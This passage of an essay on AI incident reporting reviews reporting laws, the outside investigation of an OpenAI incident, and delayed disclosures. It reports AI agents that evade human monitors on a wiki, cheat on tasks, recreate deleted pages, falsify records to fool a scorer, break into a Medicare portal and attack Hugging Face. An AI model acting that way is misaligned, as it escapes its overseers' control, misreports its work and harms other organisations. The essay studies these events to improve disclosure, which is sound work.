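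| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test of that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | The developer may amend its report but need not |
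| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | No fixed timetable |

Nolan attributes 15-day and two-day deadlines to Article 55, but they come from the code. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

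The triggers leave larger gaps than the deadlines. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is probably right about most of California's triggers, which require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the trigger for deception would apply. Agents on the wiki swapped tips for hiding from human monitors, and agents in the July incident falsified some of their own records in a test not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the July agents were trying to fool a scorer, not their developer, and that neither episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

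The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European code's categories. OpenAI did send a report about the wiki to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived.

### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI for the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident published so far. In their six days on site, the researchers could examine only the period OpenAI had set, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI explained that this period began when a model first gained administrator access to the package service and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied extra data on request and let the researchers run their AI analysts ten times faster on the third visit than on the first.

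The agreement left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The first omission soon looked serious, because Reuters revealed the wiki takeover nine days after the researchers published their report. In a footnote, they had noted that several researchers had told them these models had tended to make unauthorised message boards since at least May, but following that up was outside their remit.

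OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, it agreed from the start to let the researchers describe the scope and terms of their work. The two sides negotiated wording to describe what OpenAI had cut, and the researchers state on the first page whether anything important was removed without being mentioned in the text. This is a clever safeguard, because if OpenAI removed a major finding, either the text would mention the cut or the first-page statement would be less reassuring. But it only works if investigators are willing to publish a less reassuring statement about a company whose cooperation they will want again.

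Critics wanted investigators to have much greater access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane-crash inquiry that begins after someone has destroyed the wreckage and gives investigators only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed.

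The investigators accepted mainly because bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, so staff could answer questions and collect new data as the company's understanding changed. The researchers also wanted to avoid discouraging companies from volunteering information about misbehaving models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives another argument for a limited start. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

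Wildeford's comparison is partly unfair. OpenAI had locked up the research model rather than destroyed it, and it kept more than a thousand transcripts, although rebuilding the package service in early July erased the older message board. Krueger's complaint about dependence is harder to answer, given what the investigators have admitted about their judgement calls. Invited researchers could publish early findings first, and a body with legal powers could then take months over the rest, as US air-crash investigators do. Until such a body exists, developers could promise in advance to let investigators choose the dates and to send disputes over redaction to an outside arbiter.

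### Two late disclosures

OpenAI took weeks to tell outsiders about two other incidents, and it gave a different explanation for each.

The agents on DseWiki made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. They shared ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, they made backup pages. Seetharaman and Satter report, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people also told them that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one. Casar and another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, had already asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer.

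OpenAI admitted on 5 September that its agents had used "wiki sites" as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), like other cases it had already described, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had required a traditional security response. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web accepts the distinction between the two incidents, because the attack harmed another company's security and the wiki activity looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

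That explains why OpenAI did not handle the wiki as a security breach, but it is a poor reason for not telling the people who ran the site. A moderator was deleting pages that the agents kept replacing, and OpenAI could have said whose agents they were and whether they had stopped.

The Australian incident was a security matter. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

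Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date in the United States. On that count, OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Better monitoring might have led to earlier discovery, but OpenAI chose to wait before notifying Australia.

The email made the delay worse. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email explained that a model had run commands on the server, read internal files and created a small test file, but a busy reader could have mistaken it for an ordinary bug report. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australian officials were slow too, as the prime minister's office and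 the national cyber coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email.

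Waiting for facts makes some sense before a public announcement, which can be hard to correct, but much less before a private warning, because the victim has some of the missing facts. Services Australia could examine its own server, but old logs may have been deleted if it was warned late. If it kept logs for 90 days, the entries from the breach would have been deleted about a week after OpenAI's email arrived.

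Early warnings also take recipients time to check, and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If a check costs a recipient $5,000 and a timely warning about a real breach would save it $100,000, the warning is worth sending whenever the chance of a breach is above 5 per cent. By 12 August, OpenAI's own staff had documented the breach, so the chance was well above 5 per cent.

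Between the Australian email and Kwon's testimony, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It did so in response to its own past practice, which it described as ad hoc, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

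The cases that affect other organisations most may therefore take longest to reach the public. This delay would matter less if the affected organisations were told immediately. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. Requiring this private notice within a set number of hours would improve the framework more than requiring a faster public report.

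### Writing a public update

A public update needs much less detail than a situation report, but readers should be able to tell how firm each statement is and when to look again. For the faulty refund agent, the retailer might publish this at noon:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Heading | Update 2, Tuesday, 12:00 UTC. Replaces our 9:00 update, which is still available below |
| What we know | Our AI agent paid 361 refunds between midnight and 6:00, against about 20 on an ordinary night. They cost us about £15,000. We removed its power to make payments at 7:20, and our payment firm has recorded no refunds by the agent since |
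| What we don't know | Whether customers tricked the agent or a software update changed its behaviour. We also don't know whether other shops have the same problem |
| What we corrected | At 9:00 we said 340 refunds. The agent's own log had missed 21, which we found in our payment firm's records |
| What you should do | If you are owed a refund, you don't need to apply again. Our staff will pay it by Friday |
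| Next update | 16:00 today, even if we have nothing new |

The correction gives both numbers and explains the difference. If the retailer only changed 340 to 361, a journalist who had copied the earlier figure would not know which was right, and customers might suspect a cover-up. Staff also get fewer phone calls if they promise a time for the next update and keep to it.

An organisation that reports finding "no evidence" of a problem should also say what it searched. OpenAI's email to Services Australia stated that a review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Readers will take such a sentence as reassurance, but they can't judge it without knowing what the company searched. If true, "We checked the agent's full transcript but have not seen your server's logs" would be more informative.

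Organisations affected by the same incident should compare draft announcements before publishing. Emails and texts released in Australia show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. When the prime minister announced it, he said a claim that the agent had written files to an internal server was still under investigation. OpenAI had mentioned a test file in an email two weeks earlier. The two statements may describe the same file, and a shared list of confirmed facts could have settled whether they do. But no organisation should be able to delay another's announcement for long, because people may need the information to protect themselves.

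An update can also help an attacker, so the retailer should not publish the sentence that tricks its agent while other shops are still vulnerable to it. It can send the sentence privately to the developer and to those shops, and tell the public that it is withholding one detail until they have fixed the flaw.
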